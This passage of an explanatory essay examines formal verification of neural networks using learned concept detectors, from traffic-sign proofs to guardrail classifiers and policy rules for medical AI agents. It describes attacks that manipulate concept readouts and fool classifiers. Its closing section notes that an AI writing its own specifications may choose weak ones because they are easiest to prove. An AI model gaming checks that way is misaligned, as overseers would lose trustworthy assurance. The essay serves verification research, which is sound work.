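Rule attacks did at least as well as ordinary ones in every row, but the differences are small. Dankworth and colleagues take the results on biased data as evidence that attacks on rules are better at removing shortcuts. The vision transformer's gain of 0.013 is larger than the typical variation between its five training runs, so it is some evidence for this. ResNet-8's gain of 0.020 is well within the variation between its own runs, and the network gained just as much on the ordinary signs, which had no planted shortcut. Ordinary attacks had already raised the transformer's score from 0.132 to 0.926, so the rules account for little of its total improvement.

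On MNIST, the two kinds of retraining gave scores within 0.003 of each other for four of the five networks. The fifth, VGG-16, scored 0.986 after retraining on ordinary attacks but averaged 0.913 after retraining on rule attacks, because some of its training runs failed to converge.

Ordinary retraining did better on images that PGD had attacked. These are the results for GTSRB:

| Network | Before retraining | Ordinary attacks | Rule attacks | Control |
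|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.909 |

This is partly because the networks in the third column had trained on exactly this kind of attack. Training on rule attacks still gave a great deal of protection against an attack that the networks had not trained on, but the control did as well for LeNet-5 and better for M3. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from training on heavily altered images, whether or not the alterations break a rule.

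### A rule about unsafe code

Dankworth and colleagues also tried the method on a Qwen-3.5 language model with 0.8 billion weights, which they trained to recognise vulnerable functions in C programs. Under the rule, a function is vulnerable if it contains an unsafe memory operation and at least one of four problems, such as a missing bounds check. Readouts on the hidden layers detect these concepts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95.

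Code has no equivalent of pixels, so the attacks rename variables, insert comments or add code that never runs, none of which changes what the program does. The ordinary attack keeps the versions that change the model's answer, and the rule attack keeps those that change whether the rule holds. The F1 score on unaltered programs was 0.569 before retraining, 0.423 after retraining on ordinary attacks and 0.587 after retraining on rule attacks.

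The gain of 0.018 is smaller than the variation between runs, so these results don't show that the rules improved the model. They do suggest that retraining on rule attacks did less damage than ordinary retraining, which was also very unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.167 over five runs. The researchers retrained this model only on attacked examples, without mixing in original ones as they had for images, which may have contributed to the instability.

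### Perfect scores from conditions that never fire

Dankworth and colleagues measured how often the retrained networks follow the rules, but decided against using this as their main result because a rule holds vacuously when its condition is never met. This probably happened in Xie and colleagues' traffic-sign proofs.

The same thing appears to have happened to VGG-16. Dankworth and colleagues kept the readouts fixed while they retrained the network, so its hidden layers changed and the readouts no longer matched them. After retraining on rule attacks, the average F1 score for symbols on the artificial signs fell from 0.653 to 0.015, while the share of rules that the network satisfied on the original photographs rose from 0.910 to 0.956. Ordinary retraining had almost the same effect.

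Some arithmetic suggests where the figure of 0.956 comes from. Suppose a network labels every sign correctly, but its readouts never find all the concepts that a rule mentions. Nearly all the rules work in both directions, so a stop sign without a detected octagon or "STOP" breaks the stop-sign rule. Each image of one of the eight signs in the rules then breaks one rule out of eight, and all other images break none. In the standard GTSRB test set, 4,410 of the 12,630 images show one of these signs, so the score is

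```
1 − (4,410 / 12,630) / 8  =  0.956
```

A perfect network with perfect readouts would score lower, at about 0.94, because the faulty no-entry rule would count against it at every speed limit sign.

The scores also provide no evidence that retraining on rule attacks made the networks better at resisting those attacks. On GTSRB images altered to break the rules, four of the networks followed the rules about equally often whether they had been retrained on rule attacks or on ordinary ones. The vision transformer satisfied 56 percent of the rules after retraining on rule attacks and 65 percent after retraining on ordinary attacks.

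Dankworth and Schwalbe warned in 2025 that retraining might destroy the readouts. They suggested freezing the layers up to the readouts, or retraining the network and the readouts together or alternately. For traffic signs, refitting the readouts would take little work, because the program that draws the artificial signs can also label each one's shape, colour and symbol.

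## What does a proof establish when the concept detector can be wrong?

Even a freshly refitted readout will miss some stop signs. Suppose a verifier has proved that the car brakes on every image for which the detector outputs yes. The proof doesn't cover a single image for which the detector outputs no, even if a stop sign is in plain view:

| | Detector outputs yes | Detector outputs no |
|---|---|---|
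| Stop sign in view | The car brakes | Not covered |
| No stop sign in view | The car brakes needlessly | Not covered, but the car needn't brake |

Missed signs weaken a successful proof, but false alarms only make the proof harder, because the car has to brake for them too.

Suppose 1 percent of camera frames show a stop sign and the detector misses 2 percent of those. Out of a million frames, 10,000 show a sign, and the detector misses it in 200. The proof does not cover these 200 frames, or 1 in every 5,000 frames. At 25 frames per second, that averages one such frame every 200 seconds.

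The car may still brake in those frames, because the driving network doesn't use the detector's output. The proof rules out a failure only in the other 9,800, so it establishes that the car fails to brake for at most as many signs as the detector misses.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng and colleagues first assume a perfect detector, then show that a statistical guarantee remains without that assumption. Its probability is one minus the chance that an input has the property and the detector misses it, provided that the network also behaves safely on all the training examples. In the stop-sign example this comes to 99.98 percent, but a detector that never reported a sign would still get 99 percent, because 99 percent of frames don't show one. The miss rate among frames with a sign is a better measure of the detector.

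A proof covers fewer of the relevant cases when its rule combines several concepts. For example, the rule "if it is raining and a pedestrian is on a crossing, slow to walking pace" does not apply if the detectors miss any one of its three concepts. If they miss rain 2 percent of the time, pedestrians 3 percent and crossings 5 percent, the proof fails to cover 10 percent of the relevant cases when the misses never coincide, 9.7 percent (1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95) when they are independent, and 5 percent when they overlap as much as possible. An exception such as "unless a police officer waves the car on" adds to the uncovered cases, because a false alarm for "officer" also stops the rule from applying.

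### Why an average can't support "for every input"

A detector's miss rate of 2 percent is an average over images from a particular source, such as a year of driving. A verifier can prove that the car brakes for every image in which the detector finds a stop sign. Together, these results show that the car fails to brake for at most 2 percent of the stop signs in that source. Further verification cannot turn this average into a guarantee that the car brakes for every stop sign.

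The average miss rate also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. A detector that misses each sign in one frame out of 50 does little harm, because the car's camera captures each sign in many frames as the car approaches. The miss rate is the same if the detector always misses one particular sign out of 50, such as a faded one, but then people who live near that sign will encounter the failure every day.

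False alarms cause the opposite difficulty. Suppose the detector wrongly outputs yes for one photograph in 100,000. Testers may never come across such a photograph, but a verifier searches for them, and the rule is false if the car doesn't brake for even one.

### Rules that nothing triggers

If the detector misses every sign, the rule is vacuously true. Hardware engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Ilan Beer and colleagues, who first formalized it, reported that about 20 percent of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), checking for vacuity is now a standard step in commercial model checkers, the programs that verify such designs.

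A learned detector can pass such a check even if it responds only to static. The readouts that Dankworth and colleagues damaged by retraining could have passed it while missing nearly every real sign. Vacuity is better seen as a matter of degree here. If a detector finds 60 percent of the signs, the rule does not constrain the network on the other 40 percent.

### Two networks with the same blind spots

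A successful proof shows that the detector misses every stop sign the car ignores. The proof is therefore easiest to obtain when the two networks make the same mistakes.

Image networks do tend to make the same mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures this with error consistency, κ. It is 0 if two systems are right and wrong on the same images only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 if they always are. Different networks turned out to be more consistent with one another than people are with one another, and the highest value for a pair of networks was 0.793. If two networks each miss a share p of the signs, the share that both miss is

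```
p² + κ * p * (1 - p)
```

For p = 0.02, this is 0.04 percent if the errors are independent and 1.6 percent if κ is 0.793. In the second case, the detector catches only about a fifth of the signs that the driving network misses.

*Trivial or impossible* (2021) found similar overlap among 13 variants of the image network ResNet-18, which differed in architecture and training settings. All 13 classified the same 48.2 percent of the images correctly and the same 14.3 percent incorrectly. If their errors had been independent, even networks that were each wrong half the time would all have failed on only about 0.01 percent of the images.

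Xie and colleagues recommend a detector with a different architecture and different training data, and the difference in data seems to matter more. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared ResNet-50 with a copy trained on pictures in altered artistic styles, and with VGG-16, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same photographs as the original. Changing the pictures generally reduced the shared errors more than changing the architecture, though the difference was small for silhouettes. The suggested explanation is that any sufficiently flexible network will pick up the same shortcuts from the same dataset.

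An independent detector will make the proof harder at first, because the verifier will find signs that the detector recognises but the car doesn't respond to. These counterexamples are the method's most useful results because they show engineers what to fix.

### Detecting what usually comes with a stop sign

A detector can also do well by responding to something that usually accompanies the concept. Most stop signs stand on poles at junctions, so a detector of poles at junctions would find most of them but miss one held up by a road worker.

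Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much linear readouts depend on such companions. They used 148 concepts, such as "horse", and a late layer of ResNet-50. For each concept they trained an ordinary readout on 50 pictures that showed it and 50 that didn't. They then trained a second readout using only pictures without the concept. For "horse", they trained it to separate 50 horseless pictures that the first readout had misclassified as horse pictures from other horseless pictures. Readouts trained this way still detected the real concepts with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary ones and 50 percent for guessing.

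The experiment probably overstates the problem a little. The second readout was trained on pictures selected using the ordinary one, so it picked up some of what the ordinary one had learned from real horses. Fifty pictures of each kind is also very few for a layer of this size. But the experiment still shows that respectable accuracy is weak evidence that a readout has learned the concept itself. Readouts that accounted for where the concept was in the picture did better.

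*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the more direct approach of changing only the concept and seeing what happens. For a stop sign, that means comparing photographs of the same junction with and without the sign.

### Attacks on the detector

An attacker can change a concept by altering the example pictures that define it. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) altered the example pictures for "striped", changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, to move their activations towards the average for unrelated pictures. They then fitted readouts to the altered pictures and used TCAV to measure how much "striped" raised a network's score for "zebra".

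With the original pictures, the measure was between 0.66 and 0.90 in four layers of the network. After the attacks it was between 0.17 and 0.44, so stripes no longer seemed to matter much for zebras. Ordinary random noise also lowered the measure, mostly in one layer. In a reverse attack, Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis until "corgi" appeared important for recognising honeycombs. Changes they computed for one network also worked on a second network and on most of the tested layers of a third.

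They measured TCAV scores, not missed stripes, so these figures don't give a miss rate. But an altered readout could enter a specification under the name "striped", and the query wouldn't reveal the change. A test on clean labelled pictures from another source would probably reveal it.

The pictures *without* the concept matter as well. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, analyse a type of readout whose weights are the average activation of pictures with the concept minus the average of pictures without it. Suppose a layer has one neuron for red and one for octagonal, and stop signs have an average activation of (2, 2):

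| Pictures without the concept | Their average | Weights | What the readout detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey octagons | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | Red |
| Round red signs | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | Octagons |

The stop signs are the same in both rows. Engineers usually choose the contrasting pictures rather arbitrarily. Schnoor and colleagues demonstrate an attack that exploits this to push TCAV scores up or down. They describe the attack as a worst case and leave a general study of robustness to future work.

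A small change in the concept scores can change a concept bottleneck model's answer. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculated how small that change can be for a model with 15 bird species and 312 attributes. A change of length 0.46 was enough, which is less than 0.03 per score if all the scores change equally. Sridhar reports that a new training penalty raised the required change to over 4,200 and reduced accuracy by 2.2 percent.

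The figure of 4,200 can't be a real distance. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can be at most √312 (about 17.7) apart. If the model still distinguishes the species, a change of at most 17.7 is always enough to turn one species' scores into another's. The calculation also starts from the scores, so even the 0.46 doesn't measure how much of the photograph an attacker would have to change.

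Concept labels give bottleneck models some protection against manipulation. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a manipulation that fools networks that classify inputs by comparing them with stored examples, and reports that it can't fool ordinary bottleneck models because their training is stricter. An attacker would need a more sophisticated method, such as corrupting the process that generates and labels the concepts.

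The proof makes it harder to trick the car into ignoring a stop sign. An attacker has to find stickers that fool the detector as well as the driving network, because the car provably brakes whenever the detector reports a stop sign. This may take little extra work if the two networks have the same weaknesses.

### Measuring and limiting the misses

Engineers can't prove that a detector recognises every stop sign, but they can estimate how often it misses one. If it finds all of 3,000 signs chosen at random from those that cars encounter, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. A detector that missed 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.999^3000) of finding all 3,000. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million signs without a miss.

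Kapoor and colleagues set thresholds using conformal prediction, which relies on an argument about ranks. Suppose engineers rank 99 labelled pictures of stop signs by the detector's score. A new stop sign's score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places: below all 99, between two neighbours or above them all. If the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, the detector misses the new sign only if its score lands in one of the bottom five places, and the probability of that is 5 percent.

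A poor detector ends up with a low threshold and many false alarms, and the verifier can prove the rule only if the car brakes for all of them.

The argument needs one assumption, exchangeability. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the calibration examples and the new example must come from the same distribution, and their order must not matter. Summer pictures violate this assumption for a car that drives in snow, and an attacker can violate it deliberately. Consecutive frames from one drive are also a problem, because a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on whole runs.

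Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average. If a tenth of all signs appear at night, a detector that finds 99 percent of signs by day but only 59 percent at night still finds 95 percent overall.

Cheng and colleagues' runtime monitor may notice that conditions have changed, but not that the detector has missed a sign in an ordinary-looking image.

### Perception errors inside the proof

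Engineers can also include the detector's misses in the system they verify. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of the right heading, a rule about the aircraft rather than its images.

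The camera images go to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from Boeing that estimates the aircraft's position and heading. The verifier never analyses it. Watson and colleagues divide the positions into five bands and the headings into three, which gives 15 states. Then they run labelled images through TaxiNet and count its answers:

```
P(TaxiNet reports y, given true state s)
    =  images of s for which it reports y  /  all images of s
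```

The controller's response to each report and the aircraft's motion are both known. Together with these probabilities, they determine how likely the aircraft is to move from any state to any other in one step. The model checker PRISM can then calculate the probability that the aircraft breaks the rule within a given number of steps.

TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. The errors also differ in kind. In one state, the aircraft is slightly to one side of the centreline and points straight ahead. In the dark, TaxiNet recognised this state 125 times, but 765 times it reported that the aircraft was in the centre and pointing to one side. Watson and colleagues therefore made separate models for bright and dark conditions, each covering 20 steps, and combined them. These are the worst-case probabilities of breaking the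 rule:

| Lighting in the two periods | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

Each starting condition must hold with a probability of at least 0.9. The pooled model, which ignores lighting, gives ten times the correct figure for bright conditions and only a little over half the correct figure for dark conditions. In a second study, with a simulated model race car, the worst-case figure was 0.338 for four left turns in a row and 0.069 for four right turns.

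For longer journeys, Watson and colleagues prove a general rule. Suppose the probability of an error in one period is at most ε from any permitted start, and an aircraft that gets through the period without one is again in a permitted starting condition. The probability of an error within k periods is then at most

```
1 - (1 - ε)^k
```

With ε = 0.01 in bright conditions, the bound is 9.6 percent after ten periods. If bright and dark periods can occur in any order, the smallest usable ε reported is 0.306, and the bound is already 84 percent after five periods.

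This is a sensible way to combine averages with proof. The proof covers every starting condition and every order of lighting, while TaxiNet's errors remain probabilities. Watson and colleagues advise taking those probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified. In the models, the measured error frequencies are treated as the true ones, and the probability of each error depends only on the lighting and the current state.

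That assumption could matter a great deal for stop signs. Suppose a sign is in view for ten frames and the detector misses 2 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten is 0.02^10, or about one in 10^17. If the detector instead misses one sign in 50 in every frame and detects the rest every time, the chance is 2 percent. A model built from the counts alone would yield the first figure in both cases.

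### Has the problem moved or become smaller?

Sceptics can reasonably argue that a learned predicate only shifts the problem from verifying the network to verifying the detector. Engineers train a detector because they can't define a stop sign, and without a definition they can't prove that the detector is right. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the detector in their formal definition, where a network satisfies a rule only relative to a set of inputs and a map from concepts to numbers. They validate that map statistically.

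The sceptics also argue that engineers could get the same assurance without a proof. If 3,000 labelled photographs are enough to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 sign in 1,000, engineers could run the driving network on the same photographs. If the network brakes for all of them, they have the same bound on how often it fails to brake for a sign. A detector small enough to verify is also small enough to run in the car, where engineers could connect it directly to the brakes. The car would then brake whenever the detector outputs yes, which is all that the proof would have guaranteed.

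Defenders of such proofs reply that the possible error is now in a smaller component with a single job. People can label test cases for a stop-sign detector more easily than they can judge every action of a driving network. A regulator could supply the detector, as Xie and colleagues suggest, and test it once on far more photographs than one carmaker could collect. Each carmaker would then need only a new proof after retraining its network. The proof would also cover images nobody has photographed, including those an attacker designs, as long as the detector recognises the sign in them. Connecting the detector to the controls isn't always an option. If the rule is "never steer far left on a right bend", an override would still have to work out where to steer.

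The sceptics seem right about ordinary photographs, since a regulator could run its test images through the driving network as easily as through the detector. The case for proof therefore depends mainly on unusual and adversarial images, where the detector is also least reliable.

To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give two teams the same driving network and the same labelled photographs. One team would test the network and repair it directly. The other would train a detector, search for counterexamples and repair the network until the proof succeeded. The researchers would then compare how often each team's car failed to stop at stop signs in new cities, in bad weather and under attack. The second team would need a detector that is small enough to verify and misses far fewer signs than the driving network does to have a chance. Xie and colleagues' traffic-sign detector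 probably fell far short of that.

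## Does the same obstacle hold for language models and AI agents?

Text is already made of symbols, so a program can check exactly whether a message contains the word "painkillers". But most rules for chatbots concern what a message means, and checking that still requires a detector. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of proposed laws that would make a chatbot disclose that it isn't human when someone asks. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" both ask this, but they share only the word "a".

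Nobody can list every way of asking the question. As with stop signs, a formula over characters that always recognised it would already do the job people train a network to do. "Harmful" and "has the same meaning as" are no easier to define over strings. "True" is even harder to define, because whether "the bridge is open" is true depends on the state of the bridge.

### Cubes with no sentences in them

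A verifier can work with text once an encoder, usually a language model, has turned each sentence into a list of numbers. Casadio and colleagues used lists of 30 numbers and trained a small classifier to decide from them whether a sentence asks about a chatbot's identity. They then drew a cube around each sentence's list, as in local robustness, and used a verifier to check whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the cube. The verifier analyses only the classifier, not the encoder.

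If we change the pixels of a photograph slightly, the result is still an image. But most lists of numbers close to the one that encodes a sentence don't correspond to any sentence. We also can't run the encoder backwards to find which sentences a cube contains. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions of numbers and meanings the embedding gap.

A cube may contain only the sentence at its centre, so the proof covers almost nothing useful. Or it may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. The language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. If both sentences fall in a region where the classifier is proven to give a single answer, it must misclassify one of them.

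To measure the first problem, the researchers generated variants of their sentences by adding typos, changing words and rephrasing, and counted how many fell inside the regions. They did this for questions about identity and for medical questions, which a chatbot might have to decline:

| Region | Identity: regions proved | Identity: variants inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: variants inside |
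|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes (ε = 0.005) | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Larger cubes (ε = 0.05) | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around variants of each sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

The 989 small medical cubes together contain 10 of the 11,209 variants. A report that gave only the share of regions proved would make these cubes look like the best choice.

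The boxes in the third row do better because Casadio and colleagues drew each one around a sentence and several of its variants. Their coverage is somewhat inflated, since similar programs generated the variants used to draw the boxes and the variants used to test them. The table also uses an incomplete verifier, ERAN. Marabou proved 11.69 percent of the identity boxes and 61.57 percent of the medical ones. Training the classifier on the worst points in such boxes raised these figures to about 45 and 82 percent.

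In a second experiment, which used rephrasings from Vicuna, the regions that Marabou could verify contained 21.65 percent of the identity variants and 70.6 percent of the medical ones. These are the study's most useful figures because they estimate how much rephrased text a proof covers.

The second problem probably affects far more identity regions than the reported count of at most 3 in 3,400. That count covers regions that contained a variant of a sentence from the other class, such as "You a chump". It misses rephrasings whose meaning had changed but which were still used to draw a region, since a box drawn around such a sentence contains it by construction. Two annotators judged that 20 and 24 percent of Vicuna's rephrasings of identity questions no longer fit their label. We don't know how many regions this affects, because the researchers filtered out the least similar rephrasings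 and the annotators often disagreed about which labels were wrong.

Casadio and colleagues suggest putting the classifier in front of a chatbot so that identity and medical questions get a scripted reply. A false alarm would then be annoying but not dangerous.

### A region for "harmful"

Companies place guardrail classifiers in front of their chatbots to block harmful requests. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to verify three such classifiers that they had built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. To define "harmful", they ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier, recorded the activations just before its final weighted sum, and drew boxes around those activations.

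The final step is so simple that the proof needs no search. If activation i lies between l_i and u_i, the lowest score anywhere in the box is

```
b + min(w_1*l_1, w_1*u_1) + min(w_2*l_2, w_2*u_2) + ...
```

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose there are two activations with weights 2 and −1, b is −0.5, and a positive score means "harmful". Two toxic texts with activations (1, 0) and (2, 2) both score 1.5, so the classifier catches them. The box around them also contains (1, 2), which scores −0.5. This is a valid counterexample, but perhaps no text produces it.

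For all three classifiers, every box in the study contained a counterexample. Kezins and colleagues describe these counterexamples as safety holes. They may be right, but they can't turn the activations back into a prompt, so nobody can check whether an attacker could produce them. With a single box, a counterexample is also guaranteed if the classifier misses even one of the 10,000 texts that define the box.

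A proof for Llama would not have covered much anyway. Its single box contained only 23 percent of the toxic texts the researchers had held back, and dividing the box into clusters raised this to 28 percent at most. The researchers also replaced the boxes with bell curves and computed the probability that a point drawn from a curve scores above the threshold. This probability describes the fitted curves, and it would describe real attacks only if attackers wrote texts like those in the sample.

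### Where arithmetic closes the gap

The embedding gap is harmless when the encoding is ordinary arithmetic. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) show this in *Vehicle* with a simulation in which a changing crosswind pushes a car sideways on a road 6 metres wide. A network adjusts the car's sideways speed using the current and previous readings of its position, each of which can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres.

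The researchers proved in Agda, a proof assistant, that the car stays on the road if its controller c obeys one rule. The network N that plays this role doesn't receive metres, because engineers first rescale each reading to p = (x + 4)/8 and q = (y + 4)/8. Substituting these gives the rule in the network's terms:

```
in metres:        |x|, |y| ≤ 3.25       ⇒   |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25
for the network:  0.094 ≤ p, q ≤ 0.906  ⇒   |N(p, q) + 16p − 8q − 4| < 1.25
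```

An expert on cars can read the first line, and a verifier can check the second. The Vehicle language lets an engineer write only the first line and the rescaling, then generates a query for the verifier. The complete proof shows that any controller that obeys the rule in metres keeps the car on the road, that the second line implies the first, and that this network satisfies the second line.

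For text, no formula converts "asks whether it is talking to a robot" into ranges for 30 numbers, because a trained language model does the conversion.

### Which rules for agents have exact meanings?

An AI agent is a language model that can act by calling tools, such as a program that reads a file or orders a drug. A tool call has a name and arguments in fixed places, much like the five inputs of ACAS Xu. Many useful rules therefore need no concept detector:

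| Rule for a medical agent | What a program has to check |
|---|---|
| Work on one patient per session | The patient's identifier in each call |
| Check allergies before ordering a drug | The order of two calls |
| Don't backdate a record | A date |
| Act only for the purpose of patient care | An intention, which a call can at most declare |
| Don't give harmful advice | The meaning of a reply |

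The first four rules come from a policy that Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated into Cedar, a language for access rules. The allergy rule might look roughly like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"OrderDrug", resource)
unless { context.allergies_checked };
```

A separate program checks each call against the rules before the call runs, so no prompt can make the model skip the check. This guarantee holds however large the language model is. But Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, so another program has to set `allergies_checked` correctly.

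The guarantee also covers only tool calls. Cedar can't stop an agent from giving dangerous advice in conversation if the agent doesn't call a tool. Even a tool call can contain free text. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but whether the email is a threat depends on what its words mean.

### Translating a policy into rules

Writing such rules by hand is slow. An earlier team wrote 88 rules in English for a benchmark of medical record tasks and coded 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues automated the translation by having Gemini 3 Pro write the Cedar rules. An ordinary program then checks the rules for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply. These checks are exact, but they cover only the form of the rules. A second language model judges whether their meaning matches the English.

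Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of medical agents through their rules. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. The researchers present the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. That is probably true, but a rule that refused every change would have blocked all 259. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing a record, so an agent that did both might not have been blocked. The study measured coverage, not whether agents could still do their work, though the researchers warn that developers may switch off rules that are too strict.

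Some of the rules also came from the earlier team's program code, so the block rates don't measure translation from English alone. They don't show how often a rule misstates its sentence either. Elboher and colleagues' language models identified the wrong object in 2 to 15 percent of sentences on a much simpler task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites several systems that translate English into temporal logic, where a misplaced bracket can change a rule's meaning.

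### RepV and the meaning of "stop at the stop sign"

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) avoids translating each new rule. It checks robot plans, which are short programs that another language model writes. A plan might call `pedestrian_observed()` and then `stop()`.

RepV asks a language model whether a plan obeys a rule written in English, and the model answers yes or no with an explanation. An encoder turns the plan and explanation into 1,536 numbers, and a small trained network reduces these to ten. A flat boundary in this ten-dimensional space separates cases where the model's answer is probably right from cases where it is probably wrong. RepV reverses the answers that are probably wrong.

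To get training cases with known answers for the small network, the researchers wrote five rules in temporal logic, gave each one three English wordings, and used a model checker to label 400 plans. Training took 144 milliseconds. In one test, the language model classified a plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". RepV classified the same plan as compliant with a stated confidence of 97.1 percent, which matched the model checker's result.

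RepV's accuracy was at least 95 percent for a simulated car and a wheeled robot, and at least 90 percent for a walking robot and a drone. Each figure comes from 40 plans checked against five rules. The car's test rules were new wordings of the same five formulas, so its result shows that RepV can handle paraphrase. The walking robot and drone had different formulas, so their results are better evidence that RepV can handle new rules.

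Yang and colleagues call the stated confidence a probabilistic guarantee. It is the share of correct cases among the calibration examples that are at least as close to the centre of their cluster as the new plan is. If there are 200 such examples and 194 are correct, the guarantee is 97 percent. But if all six errors are among the 20 outermost examples, which are the ones near the new plan, only 70 percent of those 20 are correct. Like conformal prediction, the guarantee also assumes that new plans resemble the calibration examples.

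The accuracy figures measure agreement with the formulas, so they are only as good as the formulas. One of the English rules is "Always stop at the stop sign", and its formula is

```
G stop sign → F stop
```

with G for "always" and F for "eventually". By the usual convention, G applies only to "stop sign" here, so the formula means that if a stop sign is in view at every moment, the car eventually stops. This is probably just loose notation for G(stop sign → F stop), which means that whenever there is a stop sign, the car stops at some later time. But a car that drives straight through the junction and stops when it reaches its destination satisfies that too. A model checker would correctly label such a plan as compliant, and RepV would learn to agree.

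The formulas also assume that perception is correct. "Pedestrian" is true when `pedestrian_observed()` returns true, and any network that implements that function has all the problems of the stop-sign detector.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a much more ambitious programme. It calls for AI systems to come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. Sanjit Seshia, who had doubted in 2018 that perception could be formally specified, is a co-author.

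The car in the crosswind is a small example of this. Its world model is a few equations, and its specification is that the car stays on the road. The TaxiNet study is another example, and its world model includes measured error rates. Both specifications concern positions, which can be defined exactly. Critics doubt that "causes no harm" can ever be defined that exactly.

Formal definitions of harm do exist. Joseph Halpern, another co-author of the proposal, helped develop one in which an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. This definition is precise, but someone has to supply the default, a score for every outcome and a model of what causes what. Two doctors could both accept the definition and still disagree about whether a risky operation harmed a patient, because they chose different defaults.

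The world model is the other main target of criticism. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to models, not to the world, and that we lack the data to model things like human bodies well enough for strong guarantees. A proof that a drug order is safe would need such a model of the human body.

Defenders reply that the approach doesn't require a perfect model or a complete definition of harm. A model can include uncertainty, and engineers can choose a specification that is stricter than necessary. For an infusion pump, for example, they might limit the dose instead of defining harm to the patient. This is a good reply for a system with a narrow job. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, which can harm people in ways that no list of limits anticipates. A list strict enough to exclude all such harms would leave the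 assistant able to do very little.

The agent tools of 2025 and 2026 are on the narrow side of this debate. Mondl and colleagues' rules include no world model, so they control which calls an agent makes but not what happens afterwards. RepV's training labels rely on a simple finite-state model of the robot's surroundings.

### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs used to take a lot of work in such a programme, and AI is greatly reducing that work. AI systems now write long proofs that Lean, a proof assistant like Agda, can check step by step, so readers don't have to. Readers still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In mathematics this is usually manageable, because mathematicians already agree on what terms such as "prime number" mean.

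The hard part of a rule about harm is stating it formally. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but not that a predicate called `harmful` matches what people mean by the word.

Making proofs easier to write should still help a great deal with the ordinary software around a network. An AI could redo the Agda proof for the car whenever engineers change the steering, or prove that the program that sets `allergies_checked` never sets it by mistake. Easier proof writing helps less with the network itself. Daggitt and colleagues report that the largest networks verified entirely in an interactive proof assistant have a few hundred neurons, partly because a trained network doesn't divide into meaningful parts that one could reason about separately.

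Engineers could also use AI-written proofs to find mistakes in a specification. For example, they could ask an AI to prove that the stop-sign formula forbids driving through the junction without stopping. The attempt would fail, and the counterexample would show them the fault in the formula. They could test hundreds of such properties for each rule with little effort. This seems the most promising use of such proofs for rules in human terms, though it finds only the faults exposed by the properties that people or models propose.

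Having one AI write the specification, the program and the proof creates a new risk that the specification will be too weak, because weak specifications are the easiest to prove. An agent that never changes a record satisfies "no change to a record without confirmation", and a car that runs every stop sign satisfies "stop eventually" if it parks at the end of the trip. A person can catch this by reading the specification, if it is short enough. Someone could read 88 rules about medical records in an afternoon, but a world model of a hospital might be longer than the program it is meant to check.
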